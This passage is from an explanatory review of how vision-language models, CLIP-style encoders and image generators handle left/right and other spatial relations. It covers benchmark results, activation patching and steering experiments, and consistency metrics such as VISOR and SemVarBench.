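| InternVL3.5-14B | Photograph | 96.32 | 94.30 | 92.23 |
| | Description | 88.33 | 85.18 | 76.95 |
| Its language model | Description | 90.52 | 81.81 | 81.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Photograph | 94.72 | 92.22 | 88.49 |
| | Description | 70.39 | 42.81 | 41.90 |
| Its language model | Description | 63.20 | 29.12 | 24.81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Photograph | 85.35 | 75.15 | 72.57 |
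| | Description | 62.46 | 52.43 | 35.77 |
| Its language model | Description | 52.86 | 7.63 | 7.51 |

All ten models scored higher on every measure with pictures than with written descriptions of the layout. The gap was large for Qwen3-VL-4B, whose both-pass rate for role reversals was 92% with pictures but 43% with descriptions, even though the descriptions contained the answer.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model is one of the two Vicuna versions that nearly always answered "left" or "above" when given descriptions of the colored shapes. On the What'sUp descriptions, both versions again had item accuracy close to 50% and passed fewer than 8% of pairs, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

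### What happens inside the models

To find out how models arrive at correct answers, Song and colleagues used activation patching on LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. These models break an image and a question into small units called tokens, each covering a patch of the image or a piece of a word. They represent each token as a list of numbers and update it in a series of layers. Patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another:

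1. The model answers both questions in a pair, such as a location swap, and the researchers save its internal numbers.
2. They run the model on the second question again, but at one layer they replace the numbers for certain tokens with those from the first question.
3. If the model now prefers the answer to the first question, those tokens carried information that determines the answer at that layer.

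For location swaps, copying all the image tokens in the early layers almost always restored the first answer. In the middle layers, copying the words in the question that name the two objects had the largest effect, and in the late layers, copying the last token before the answer did. So information about where the objects are seems to pass from the image to the objects' names in the question, and then to the answer.

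For role reversals, the object names and the last token again had the main effects. The image tokens necessarily had none, because their activations are the same for both versions of the question: the image comes before the question, and these models process tokens in order.

Location information in the models' internal values for the objects' names also affected the answers directly. To get a numerical signature for each position, such as "left" or "right", the researchers subtracted what was typical of each object from its values and averaged the results over many objects in that position. They then swapped the signatures of the two objects in the question without changing the picture or the words. At the most effective layer, this reversed the model's preference in 75.0% of cases for LLaVA, 93.8% for InternVL and 87.5% for Pixtral. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

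*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* gives further evidence that answers about left and right depend on location information from the image. The models it tests attach a position code to each image patch. Rotating these codes by 180° without changing the patches gave the same answer as rotating the whole image on 76.2% to 82.2% of left/right questions.

#### Strengthening the roles

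The answer to a spatial question depends on where both objects are and which one the question asks about. Song and colleagues looked for a signature of an object's role in the question by comparing the model's internal numbers for the same object when it was the one to locate and when it was the reference point, then averaging the differences. They used two phrasings that name the objects in opposite orders, so the result doesn't simply reflect which object comes first.

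Weakening this signature made the correct answer less likely. Strengthening it is a form of steering, which adjusts a model's internal numbers as it runs instead of retraining it. The researchers worked out the signature, the layer and the strength from the colored shapes, then applied them unchanged to photographs. The table shows the both-pass rate (%) for role reversals on What'sUp's furniture photographs before and after steering.

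| | Photograph | Description | Description, language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 70.6 → 73.9 | 52.2 → 54.9 | 38.6 → 43.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 96.1 → 96.6 | 78.7 → 80.9 | 46.9 → 50.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 69.1 → 72.3 | 57.8 → 65.7 | 50.0 → 58.8 |

All nine rates rose, and for eight of them the 95% confidence interval for the gain excluded zero. Results on role reversals also improved in all nine settings on a second set of photographs, by up to 13.2 points. The signature from simple drawings therefore captures something the models use for real scenes.

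But the gains with photographs were small. Pixtral still failed more than a quarter of the role reversals after steering, so either most of its errors have another cause or steering only partly corrects the problem. The patching results don't show which explanation is right, because Song and colleagues used only pairs that the model had answered correctly. *Pathological Truth Bias* did patch errors. It copied numbers from a run in which LLaVA-1.5 correctly rejected a false statement into a run in which the model had accepted a false statement, and this corrected the answer in about 23% of attempts.

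### Which pairs are still difficult in 2026?

Telling left from right is nearly solved for uncluttered photographs of two clearly separated objects. Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer now pass around 90% of such pairs, and o4-mini matched people on RocketScience's left/right groups in 2025. Models still make errors on harder scenes. In *SpatialChain* (2026), whose test questions favor complex cases, Claude 4.6 correctly answered 76% of "left of" questions and 83% of "right of" questions. These figures score each question separately, so the share of matched pairs in which it answers both correctly could be lower.

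#### Depth

Models often judge distance by how high an object is in the picture. This usually works, because objects farther away on the ground appear higher in a photograph. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, separated questions where this shortcut gives the right answer from those where it gives the wrong one. On EmbSpatial-Bench, Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model than those Song and colleagues tested, got 73.3% of the first kind right and 41.7% of the second. On CV-Bench, it got 98.1% and 90.8%, a smaller gap.

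Assuming that the higher object in an image is farther away gives the right answer to 80.9% of EmbSpatial-Bench's depth questions and the wrong answer to only 10.7%, so an overall score reveals little about whether a model relies on this shortcut. In the remaining questions, the objects are at nearly the same height. Min and colleagues therefore built scenes inside a tunnel, where objects can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling. This let them move an object up or down without changing which one was farther away. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.78 when the farther object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower.

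More training on spatial questions didn't reliably help. After two million extra examples, the gap on EmbSpatial-Bench grew from 22 to 37 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B but shrank slightly for NVILA-Lite-2B, another small model. Min and colleagues found that models represent left and right internally as clear opposites but often mix up "above" with "far".

#### Changed viewpoints

In *CVT-Bench*, Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) gave models one view of a scene and asked how the objects would be arranged if the observer moved around them in steps of 45°. The models had to imagine each new view, whereas a location swap shows them a new picture. The benchmark has 11,833 questions about 100 computer-generated scenes and 100 real rooms.

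Half and full turns create familiar kinds of pairs. A half turn swaps left with right and front with behind, so every answer flips, while a full turn restores the original view and leaves the answers unchanged. A quarter turn exchanges the left-right and front-behind axes, so an object on the left may end up in front.

The five models handled full turns almost perfectly when they saw one scene at a time. On the computer-generated scenes, their answers matched those for the original view 99.1% of the time, even though the wording differed. This equivalence pair is much easier than a converse rewrite, which Zhang's models often failed even after writing down the correct relation. Quarter turns caused the most errors. The models' wrong answers after a quarter turn usually fitted the original view or a half turn better than other, equally wrong answers did.

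Vellamcheti and colleagues also checked whether all of a model's answers about a scene could be true together. For example, if a model puts A left of B, B left of C and C left of A from the same viewpoint, no arrangement of the objects fits. This extends the consistency check from pairs of questions to dozens. The table gives results for images of the computer-generated scenes. F1 measures accuracy on questions with several correct answers, such as "left" and "behind", and penalizes both wrong and missing answers.

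| | F1, one scene at a time (%) | F1, many scenes (%) | Scenes with compatible answers, one at a time (%) | Many scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.2 | 68.2 | 97 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 63 | 38 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 73.3 | 54.3 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 (open version) | 71.8 | 53.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.0 | 45.9 | 8 | 0 |

In the "many scenes" condition, each prompt contained 20 scenes and their questions. GPT-5.2 was given only 10, so its smaller drop can't be compared fairly with the other models' drops. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drop. When the researchers replaced the other scenes with irrelevant text of the same length, Gemini's F1 on a subset of scenes recovered from 69.5% to 88.3%.

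Compatible answers can still be wrong. Across all models and input types, 46.3% of the computer-generated scenes had compatible answers when the models saw them one at a time, but only about 3% had no errors. The task isn't easy for people either. Three people who answered about 180 questions on three of these scenes had an F1 of 84.9%, compared with the models' average of 79.9% on the same questions.

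*Same Space or Not* (2026) finds a much larger gap between people and models. It tests newer models on 1,000 questions about views that are supposed to show the same scene but contradict each other. The table shows accuracy in percent for three kinds of change.

| | Objects swapped | Object moved | Object rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.03 | 71.60 | 76.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.08 | 27.20 | 7.23 |
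| GPT-5.6 Pro | 58.42 | 14.40 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.53 | 13.20 | 9.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.60 | 14.00 | 5.20 |
| Grok 4.5 | 22.77 | 12.00 | 7.80 |

GPT-6 Astra Pro comes close to human accuracy at detecting when objects have swapped places, even across a change of viewpoint, and is far ahead of the other models. A model can detect a swap by comparing the order of the objects. An object that turns on the spot keeps its place, so the model has to work out which way the object should face from the new viewpoint. Every model got fewer than 10% of the questions about turned objects right.

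## Why do models get one half of a pair wrong?

To get both halves of a spatial pair right, a model has to record where the objects are, connect that layout to the words, and keep the connection until it answers. It can fail at any of these steps, and the score doesn't show which. Researchers who examined the models' internals in 2026 found failures at all three steps, but in different kinds of model.

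### Dual encoders: is the relation lost or out of reach?

CLIP and similar models compute a list of numbers for each patch in a grid over the image, then pool these lists into a single vector that represents the whole image. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten such encoders to find out where the distinction between left and right is lost. They distinguish two failures. In a pooling failure, the patches contain the information about which object is on the left, but the pooled vector doesn't. In an access failure, the pooled vector contains the information, but the comparison with a caption doesn't use it.

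#### In the vector but out of reach

The evidence for an access failure comes from What'sUp's furniture photographs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained a linear probe to tell from the pooled vector whether an object was to the left or right of the table or chair. To isolate the relevant part of the vector, they took half the difference between the vector for an image, z(I), and the vector for its mirror image, z(I′):

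z⁻ = ½ [z(I) − z(I′)]

Anything that mirroring leaves unchanged, such as which objects are present, cancels out. The probe used what remained to distinguish left from right, with 77.1% to 99.0% accuracy depending on the encoder.

The encoders' own similarity scores were no better than chance. Given a caption and two photographs of the same objects, the encoders preferred the correct photograph 50.2% of the time on average. Suppose that the vectors for the two photographs differ by Δi, and the vectors for the "left" and "right" captions differ by Δt. Changing the word in the caption then shifts the model's preference between the photographs by

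Δi · Δt = |Δi| |Δt| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two differences. At 90° the shift is zero, however different the photographs are. For all ten encoders, the angle between the left/right direction in the images and the one in the captions was within 5° of 90°.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested whether better captions would solve the problem by searching a million captions for each of ten encoders. Nine encoders stayed near chance. For the tenth, ConvNeXt-CLIP, the search found a wording with a median accuracy of 67.8% on objects that weren't used to choose it. The wording is unnatural, though, and includes the phrase "the the blanket lies on the left-hand side of the the chair".

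Koishigarina and colleagues had found a similar mismatch for colors and repaired it by training a single matrix to adjust the text vectors. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tried a more limited adjustment for spatial relations, rotating only the captions' spatial directions onto those of the images, but it failed.

#### Lost in pooling

In the furniture photographs, the table stays in place while an object such as a mug moves from one side to the other. A probe could succeed by detecting which side of the table is occupied, without linking that position to the mug. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou ruled this out with a second set of images. They pasted two cut-out objects onto a plain background and moved them around each other in quarter turns, keeping both upright, to produce right, below, left and above arrangements. The left and right versions have objects in the same two places and differ only in which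 object is in which place.

On these images, the pooled vector showed almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other (99.8% to 100%), but a probe for which object was on the left scored only 46.3% to 58.7%. More flexible classifiers did little better. They recovered an artificial signal of the same strength almost perfectly, so the classifiers were probably not the problem. The patches still contained the answer, since a method that read them directly chose the correct one of four arrangements 81.1% to 98.6% of the time.

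The pooling failure may also be the more important one in practice. On VSR, a set of more cluttered photographs, a probe of the pooled vector scored 47.5% to 52.7% at distinguishing left from right, which is chance level. So the evidence that encoders keep this information but can't use it applies only to simple photographs of two objects.

#### Going back to the patches

The patch-based method needs no training. It measures how well each patch matches the word "cup" and uses these matches as weights to calculate the cup's average horizontal position. It does the same for the plate and checks which object is farther left. The calculation is identical for "the cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is right of the cup", so this part of the score is the same for any sentence and its converse rewrite.

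Mostajabdaveh and Zhou added it to an image search over 118,287 photographs. They compared photographs that fitted the query with others that had the same two kinds of object the other way round. The encoders alone ranked the right photograph higher 51% to 53% of the time, and the new score did so 81% to 96% of the time. But the query must already be split into two objects and a relation. When a simple program had to extract these from freely worded queries, average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 62.8%, mainly because the program couldn't interpret most of them.

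#### Why didn't training on exact opposites help?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues pointed out that CLIP can usually pick the right caption out of a training batch from the objects alone. An obvious remedy is to add a mirrored copy of each image to the same batch, with "left" and "right" swapped in its caption.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained three small CLIP models this way, with 1,024 examples per batch. They trained three more on the same 65,536 examples but always kept the opposites in different batches. On the What'sUp photographs, where chance is 50%, the models trained with opposites together scored 47.1% to 52.9%, and the others scored 39.8% to 48.5%. Having the opposites together made no difference on the rotated objects, where all six models chose the correct caption out of four 22.1% to 26.6% of the time and chance is 25%.

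The models had learned something about left and right, since a probe of the pooled vector got 70.8% on What'sUp even for those trained with opposites together. But the image and caption directions for spatial relations were still almost perpendicular, so the similarity score couldn't reflect what the models had learned. It is less clear why training didn't align these directions, but one possible factor is that a model can reject 1,022 of the 1,023 wrong captions in a batch without using the relation.

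The amount of data may matter too. CLIP learned from 400 million images, thousands of times more than these models did. The four-way result is also weaker evidence than the What'sUp result, because with these models even the method that reads the patches got only 31.8% to 36.8% of the rotated images right. The models may have barely learned to represent such layouts. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also cite a 2023 experiment by Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque, in which fine-tuning an existing CLIP model on left/right swaps raised accuracy from 49% to 56–57%. So exact opposites aren't enough at this scale, but they might help in a larger model.

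### Generative models: where do left and right come from?

Generative models pass a grid of image tokens from the vision encoder to a language model instead of compressing the image into one vector, so they avoid this pooling failure. They can still get half of a pair wrong if the tokens don't contain the layout or the language model doesn't use it.

#### Moving the position codes

Enhao Cui and colleagues rotated the image patches' position codes by 180° and, separately, mirrored only the column codes. If a cup is on the left of the photograph, mirroring leaves its pixels there but gives its patches the codes they would have on the right. They then compared the model's answer with the one it gave when they flipped the photograph itself.

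| | Agreement with the flipped photograph, original codes (%) | Agreement with the flipped photograph, mirrored codes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3 | 89.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8 | 84.3 |

Language models number their tokens too, so the researchers also mirrored the column positions there. This changed less than 3% of the answers the models had got right for both the original and the flipped photograph. This is a weak test for Qwen2.5-VL, because the edit hardly changes the model's internal numbers, but reversing the order of the image tokens also had little effect. When the researchers removed the column information from the encoder, accuracy on left and right fell to about 50% in the three models they tested, while accuracy on up and down changed by at most 5.6 percentage points.

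The agreement figures are high partly because the edits disrupt the model. These questions have only two options, so any edit that confuses the model can produce the "flipped" answer. Randomly rearranging the columns helps to separate this disruption from the effect of the objects' order. In four models, rearrangements that reversed the order of the two objects changed 19 to 31 percentage points more answers than rearrangements that kept it. The answers therefore tend to follow the objects' order in the position codes, but even rearrangements that kept the order changed 17% to 44% of answers.

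What'sUp has four options, so a confused model could also switch to "on" or "under". With mirrored codes, 72% to 95% of the left/right answers that had been correct for both versions of the photograph switched to the opposite side. This is good evidence that the models encode left and right and usually use that information.

#### A main route and a backup

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, a different team (Kelly Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studied how information about the layout gets from the vision encoder to the answer. They showed models three objects, such as colored squares, in a row or column and asked for the color of the square next to another one.

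Using probes, researchers could read each square's place in the row from the image tokens almost perfectly. More surprisingly, the background held the same information. The tokens above and below the left square carried a signal for "left", forming a strip across the image. To check whether the models used this signal, the researchers replaced the tokens for the left and right squares with tokens from another image, so that the colors stayed where they were but the position signals were swapped. Replacing only the squares' own tokens didn't reliably change the answer, but replacing the whole strips did.

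They then removed the position signal by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-colored square that had been alone in the middle of an image, and the background with that of an empty image. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the 33.3% expected from guessing. In this condition, exchanging the squares' tokens did change the answer, but only in the middle layers of the language model. So the language model seems to work out the order itself, as a partial backup, when the vision encoder doesn't supply it.

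The position-code experiments are consistent with a backup of this kind. After Enhao Cui's team removed the column codes, two of the models still answered correctly for both versions of some photographs. When the team also mirrored the order and position numbers of the tokens in the language model, about 30% of those answers changed, though there were fewer than 50 such answers per model.

#### Making the layout signal stronger

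If the main route carries the layout but too weakly, strengthening the signal should correct some errors. Kelly Cui and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset by adding to every image token the directions that their probes had found. The edit didn't depend on where the objects were or on the correct answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | No change | Random directions | Position directions | Errors corrected by position directions |
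|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 53 | 57 | 72 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60 | 65 | 82 | 54.5 |

Random directions corrected only 9.6% and 13.1% of the errors, so most of the improvement comes from the position signal. The researchers chose a separate strength for each question, so these results are probably better than a user could achieve. But they report that the gains persisted when they chose the strength on one set of questions and tested it on another.

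In these two small models, many errors therefore seem to occur because the layout is in the image tokens but doesn't influence the answer enough. The exact cause is less certain, because directions learned from horizontal arrangements corrected 33% of errors on vertical questions, almost as many as the 35% corrected by directions learned from vertical arrangements. The edit may sharpen the whole layout instead of restoring the specific relation the model missed.

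### Losing a true relation at the answer

Writing out its reasoning gives a model another chance to make a mistake. Zhang studied this mainly with pictures of overlapping shapes, where the model has to say which shape is in front. Across seven open models, writing out the reasoning first turned 3,014 right answers into wrong ones and 2,502 wrong answers into right ones.

In 56.6% of the losses, the last relation the model wrote before its conclusion was false. In another 23.8%, the model wrote a true relation but then gave the wrong answer, and in the rest it stated no relation. When models wrote a false relation, the true one was often still available internally. In three models, a probe recovered the correct depth order with 88% to 93% accuracy at the point where the model was writing its claim.

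#### From "F is in front of K" to "Is K behind F?"

When models failed to recognize a true relation, it was usually on a converse question, such as "Is K behind F?" after "F is in front of K". They got 29.5% of converse questions wrong, compared with 2.4% of questions that restated the written relation.

Zhang also replaced the first relation in the models' reasoning with the true one and let them continue from there. With "F is in front of K" already written, Molmo-7B-D got 99.0% of restatements right and 96.3% of questions that negated the claim, but only 17.1% of converse questions. Guessing would give 50%, so the model wasn't simply unsure about the converse; it usually answered "no". These scores are close to those of a model that answers "yes" only when the question repeats the written sentence, which would get 100%, 100% and 0%.

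Molmo is an extreme case, because in 61% of its losses it wrote a true relation and then gave a wrong answer. The same was true of only 2% of Qwen3-VL-8B's losses, nearly all of which came from writing a false relation. Two models that both reason before answering can therefore fail a converse pair for different reasons.

#### Do models look at the image again?

Zhang tested whether models correct false statements in their own reasoning by checking them against the image. The test kept a model's written reasoning, without its conclusion, and mirrored the photograph. It used 151 left/right photographs, for which mirroring reverses the correct answer. When the seven open models answered directly, mirroring reduced the share of answers that fitted the original photograph by 69.6 percentage points on average. When their earlier reasoning was in place, the share fell by only 3.4 points. In 125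 cases the written relation was false from the start, and the models never corrected it.

It makes sense for a model to rely on its own reasoning, but when that text is wrong, the image no longer has much influence. Neither the length of the text nor forgetting the image seems to explain this. Meaningless filler of the same length, placed in a separate turn, changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, and showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points.

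Zhang ran a similar test on six frontier models, using 150 questions about difficult images of overlapping shapes. The second image in each pair reversed which shape was in front. The table shows how much this reversal reduced the share of answers that matched the first image, in percentage points. A score of 100 means the answer always followed the image, and 0 means it ignored the change.

| | New reasoning for each image | Earlier reasoning kept | Reasoning when answering |
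|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 95.3 | 92.0 | Not reported |
| GPT-6-Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 | Nearly always |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.7 | 74.0 | Always for the second image |
| HY4 | 44.0 | 4.1 | Off, with some exceptions |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.3 | 2.7 | Off |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58.0 | 1.3 | Off |

Gemini, GPT and Claude changed their answers when given the new image, while HY4, DeepSeek and Qwen mostly kept their earlier answers. However, Zhang had turned reasoning off for the latter three, so the difference may come from the settings rather than the models. Reasoning may not always be necessary, since GPT-6-Astra answered 59 pairs from an easier set of images without it, and its answers matched the image every time.

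Checking the image again also didn't reliably lead Claude to correct its own mistakes. In 17 of the 150 cases, the relation it had written was false for the first image. It usually kept the wrong answer for that image, then switched when it saw the second one, for which the original answer would have been right. It seems to have detected the change of image but not the error in its original description.

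### Which explanations compete?

The findings on CLIP and on generative models are compatible because the models use image information differently. A score near chance for CLIP doesn't show that its patches lack layout information, or that a language model couldn't use it. Zhang's results on the answer step also don't rule out the other explanations, since they apply only to models that write a relation before they answer. If such a model writes the true relation but answers wrongly, it had the layout right and made the error at the answer step.

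The explanations that do compete concern generative models that answer directly. In 64% to 93% of the errors that Enhao Cui and colleagues examined in three of these models, the model gave the same relation again when the researchers exchanged the two objects in the question. At least four causes could produce this result:

- The model knows where both objects are but doesn't keep track of which one the question is about.
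- It can't find one or both of the objects.
- It ignores the reference object and reports which side of the picture the other object is on. If both are in the left half, it says "left" for either.
- It prefers a particular word. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" to 71.0% of left/right questions, although this was correct for only 47.8%.

Testing a model with a blank image can reveal a fixed preference for one answer. Among Qwen2.5-VL-3B's wrong answers to left/right questions, 93.2% matched the answer it gave with a plain gray image, compared with 62.5% of its right answers. InternVL3-2B's wrong answers were no more likely than its right ones to match its gray-image answers, so a fixed preference explains its errors less well.

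Attempts to repair models also suggest different causes. Kelly Cui's team corrected many errors by strengthening the layout signal, which suggests that the models weren't getting enough information from the image. Song and colleagues strengthened the signal for each object's role in the question and gained only a few points on photographs. Enhao Cui's team found that the language model can be what needs to change. They swapped components between Qwen2.5-VL-3B and SpatialLadder, a version of it fine-tuned on spatial questions. The original vision encoder with the fine-tuned language model kept all of SpatialLadder's improvement, while the fine-tuned encoder with the original language model did worse than the original model.

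These experiments used different models and questions, and the causes can occur together, so the results don't show which cause is most common. Applying both kinds of repair to the same failed pairs would test this more directly. If strengthening the layout fixes a pair and strengthening the roles doesn't, the model probably identified which object the question was about but had too little information about where it was.

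## Do image generators draw the same layout for equivalent prompts?

A tester can ask "Is the cat to the left of the dog?" and "Is the dog to the right of the cat?" about the same photograph and compare the answers. A text-to-image model draws a new picture for each prompt, so the tester has to compare layouts instead. The model is consistent if "a cat to the left of a dog" and "a dog to the right of a cat" both produce a cat on the left, or if both produce a dog on the left, although both pictures are wrong in the second case.

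Chance also matters more because most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. A number called the seed determines the noise, so the same prompt can give different layouts with different seeds. Two equivalent prompts may therefore give different layouts even if the change of wording had no effect. A tester can generate several pictures from one prompt to see how often their layouts differ, or start both prompts from the same noise.

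### How VISOR scores pictures

In *Benchmarking Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2022) tested image generators on a set of prompts that included equivalent ones. They took the 3,160 possible pairs of 80 common types of object and wrote eight prompts for each pair, using "left", "right", "above" and "below" with each object named first in turn. Each model drew four pictures for each of the 25,280 prompts.

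VISOR uses an object detector to draw a box around each object it finds. If the detector finds both objects, a program compares the centers of their boxes. A picture for "a cat to the left of a dog" is correct if the cat's center is farther left than the dog's, by any amount. The same rule covers "a dog to the right of a cat", so the two prompts are exactly equivalent. But a picture with the cat mostly above the dog and very slightly to the left also passes, while the judge in SpatialBench-UC might abstain.

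The researchers reported several versions of the score:

- Object accuracy is the share of pictures that contain both objects.
- Unconditional VISOR is the share of all pictures that contain both objects in the right relation.
- Conditional VISOR is the share in the right relation among pictures that contain both objects. Random placement would give 50%.
- VISOR-n is the share of prompts for which at least n of the four pictures are correct.

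The table gives some of the results, in percent.

| | Object accuracy | Unconditional | Conditional | At least 1 of 4 | All 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 63.93 | 37.89 | 59.27 | 73.59 | 7.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 47.83 | 30.25 | 63.24 | 64.42 | 4.70 |
| Stable Diffusion | 29.86 | 18.81 | 62.98 | 46.60 | 1.63 |
| CogView2 | 18.47 | 12.17 | 65.89 | 33.47 | 0.57 |
| GLIDE | 3.36 | 1.98 | 59.06 | 6.72 | 0.03 |

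DALL-E 2 had the best unconditional score, 37.89%, because it drew both objects most often. When it drew both, it placed them correctly only 59% of the time. Some prompts were much easier than others. All four DALL-E 2 pictures were correct for 7.49% of prompts, but that figure would be about 2% if every picture had the same 37.89% chance of being correct.

Crowd workers judged 1,000 pictures from each of four models, and their judgments ranked the models in the same order as VISOR did. On single pictures, they matched the conditional score only about 75% to 77% of the time. Generators sometimes merged the two objects, for example by drawing an animal as a pattern on a piece of furniture. The workers reported merged objects in 32% of DALL-E 2's pictures. The centers of such objects can be so close together that VISOR's verdict is almost arbitrary.

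#### Older metrics and inverted captions

To show why they needed a new score, Gokhale and colleagues also inverted the relation in each caption, for example from "left" to "right", and scored the same picture again with older metrics. These included CLIPScore, which measures how similar CLIP's representations of the picture and the caption are, and metrics that compare the prompt with a machine-generated caption of the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, no metric's average changed by more than 0.0018 for any model.

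Even a perfect metric would change only modestly here, because many of the pictures were wrong to begin with. About 38% of DALL-E 2's pictures matched the original caption and 26% matched the inverted one, so a perfect pass-or-fail metric would drop by about 0.12, still more than 60 times the change in CLIPScore. CLIP's insensitivity is expected, because its text encoder often fails to preserve which object is on the left.

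### Did equivalent prompts give the same layout?

Gokhale and colleagues measured consistency by comparing the pictures generated from equivalent prompts, such as "a cat above a dog" and "a dog below a cat". They counted only cases where the detector found both objects. DALL-E 2 was the least consistent model, at 48.45%, and CogView2 was the most consistent, at 66.33%.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often two unrelated pictures would agree. Suppose each picture is correct with probability p, independently of the other. Both are correct with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². The layouts match in either case, so the expected agreement is

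p² + (1 − p)².

For DALL-E 2, p is the conditional score of 0.593, so the expected agreement is 0.593² + 0.407² ≈ 52%. The table compares expected and measured agreement, in percent, for all eight models in the consistency test. Composable Diffusion is a method for combining parts of a prompt.

| | Conditional VISOR | Expected agreement | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 65.89 | 55.0 | 66.33 |
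| Stable Diffusion with Composable Diffusion | 64.41 | 54.2 | 62.37 |
| GLIDE with Composable Diffusion | 63.21 | 53.5 | 58.02 |
| Stable Diffusion | 62.98 | 53.4 | 57.71 |
| GLIDE | 59.06 | 51.6 | 55.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 63.24 | 53.5 | 54.64 |
| DALL-E mini | 59.67 | 51.9 | 54.36 |
| DALL-E 2 | 59.27 | 51.7 | 48.45 |

I don't think the figures support Gokhale and colleagues' conclusion that rephrasing a prompt can have a large influence on whether the layout is correct. DALL-E 2's agreement is only about three points below the level expected from two unrelated pictures, so its main problem seems to be that it placed objects almost at random. Rewording didn't make Stable Diffusion 2.1 much worse on average either. Its unconditional score fell from 30.47% to 29.99% when a language model rephrased 500 of the prompts.

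It isn't clear why DALL-E 2 fell below the expected level. A tendency to draw the first-mentioned object on the left would have this effect, because equivalent prompts name the objects in opposite orders. But it would also make "left" prompts more successful than "right" prompts, and DALL-E 2's conditional scores for the two were nearly equal, at 56.47% and 56.51%.

#### Consistent but half wrong

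CogView2's agreement was 11 points above the expected level, so its pictures for equivalent prompts tended to be right or wrong together. This could happen without any understanding of the converse. A generator that always puts the cat on the left and the dog on the right would get "a cat to the left of a dog" and "a dog to the right of a cat" right, and both prompts for the opposite layout wrong. Its agreement would be 100%, even though half of its pictures would be wrong. A weaker bias, such as usually drawing airplanes above other objects, would also raise agreement.

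The two models' scores also cover very different shares of the prompts. If the pictures in a pair were independent, both would contain both objects in about 41% of pairs for DALL-E 2 and 3% for CogView2. Those few CogView2 pairs probably involve objects that are easy to draw together, and Gokhale and colleagues found that generators place such objects more accurately.

### Comparing changes that matter with changes that don't

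Contrast pairs would expose a generator with a fixed layout. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, combined them with equivalence pairs in a benchmark called SemVarBench. Each item has three sentences:

- T0, the original: "A cat chasing a mouse."
- T1, with a different meaning: "A mouse chasing a cat."
- T2, with the same meaning as T0: "A mouse being chased by a cat."

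The sentence patterns come from 171 Winoground caption pairs, and the test set has 648 items. A generator draws a picture for each of three sentences, giving I0, I1 and I2. A vision-language model then scores how well each sentence matches each picture. The score, S, ranges from 0 to 1, with half for the objects and half for the relation.

Two sums measure how much the scores change from one picture to the other:

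Dchange = |S(T0, I1) − S(T0, I0)| + |S(T1, I1) − S(T1, I0)|

Dsame = |S(T0, I2) − S(T0, I0)| + |S(T2, I2) − S(T2, I0)|

The final score, SemVarEffect, is Dchange − Dsame. Ideally, when the meaning changes, the mismatched picture loses the whole relation half of its score, so each term in Dchange is 0.5 and the sum is 1. Rewording alone should change nothing, so Dsame should be 0. Random differences between pictures add to both sums, so the subtraction removes some of their effect.

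In the cat-and-mouse example, the picture for "A mouse chasing a cat" scores 0.65 with its own sentence, while the original picture scores 0.55 with that sentence. With the original sentence, the two pictures score 0.95 and 0.98. Dchange is therefore 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. Dsame is 0.04, so SemVarEffect is only 0.09. The generator seems to have drawn a cat chasing a mouse both times. Yet the three pictures average 0.85 with their own sentences, which looks good.

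The table shows results for some of the 13 generators, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| | Average match | Dchange | Dsame | SemVarEffect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogView-3-Plus | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ideogram 2 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

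(Rounding explains why some rows are off by 0.01.)

Rewording a prompt changed Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures almost as much when the meaning stayed the same as when it changed. Even for the best generators, rewordings that kept the meaning caused more than half as much change as those that altered it. Results also depended on the kind of change. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Ideogram 2 scored 0.19 on attributes, such as colors, but 0.07 on relations.

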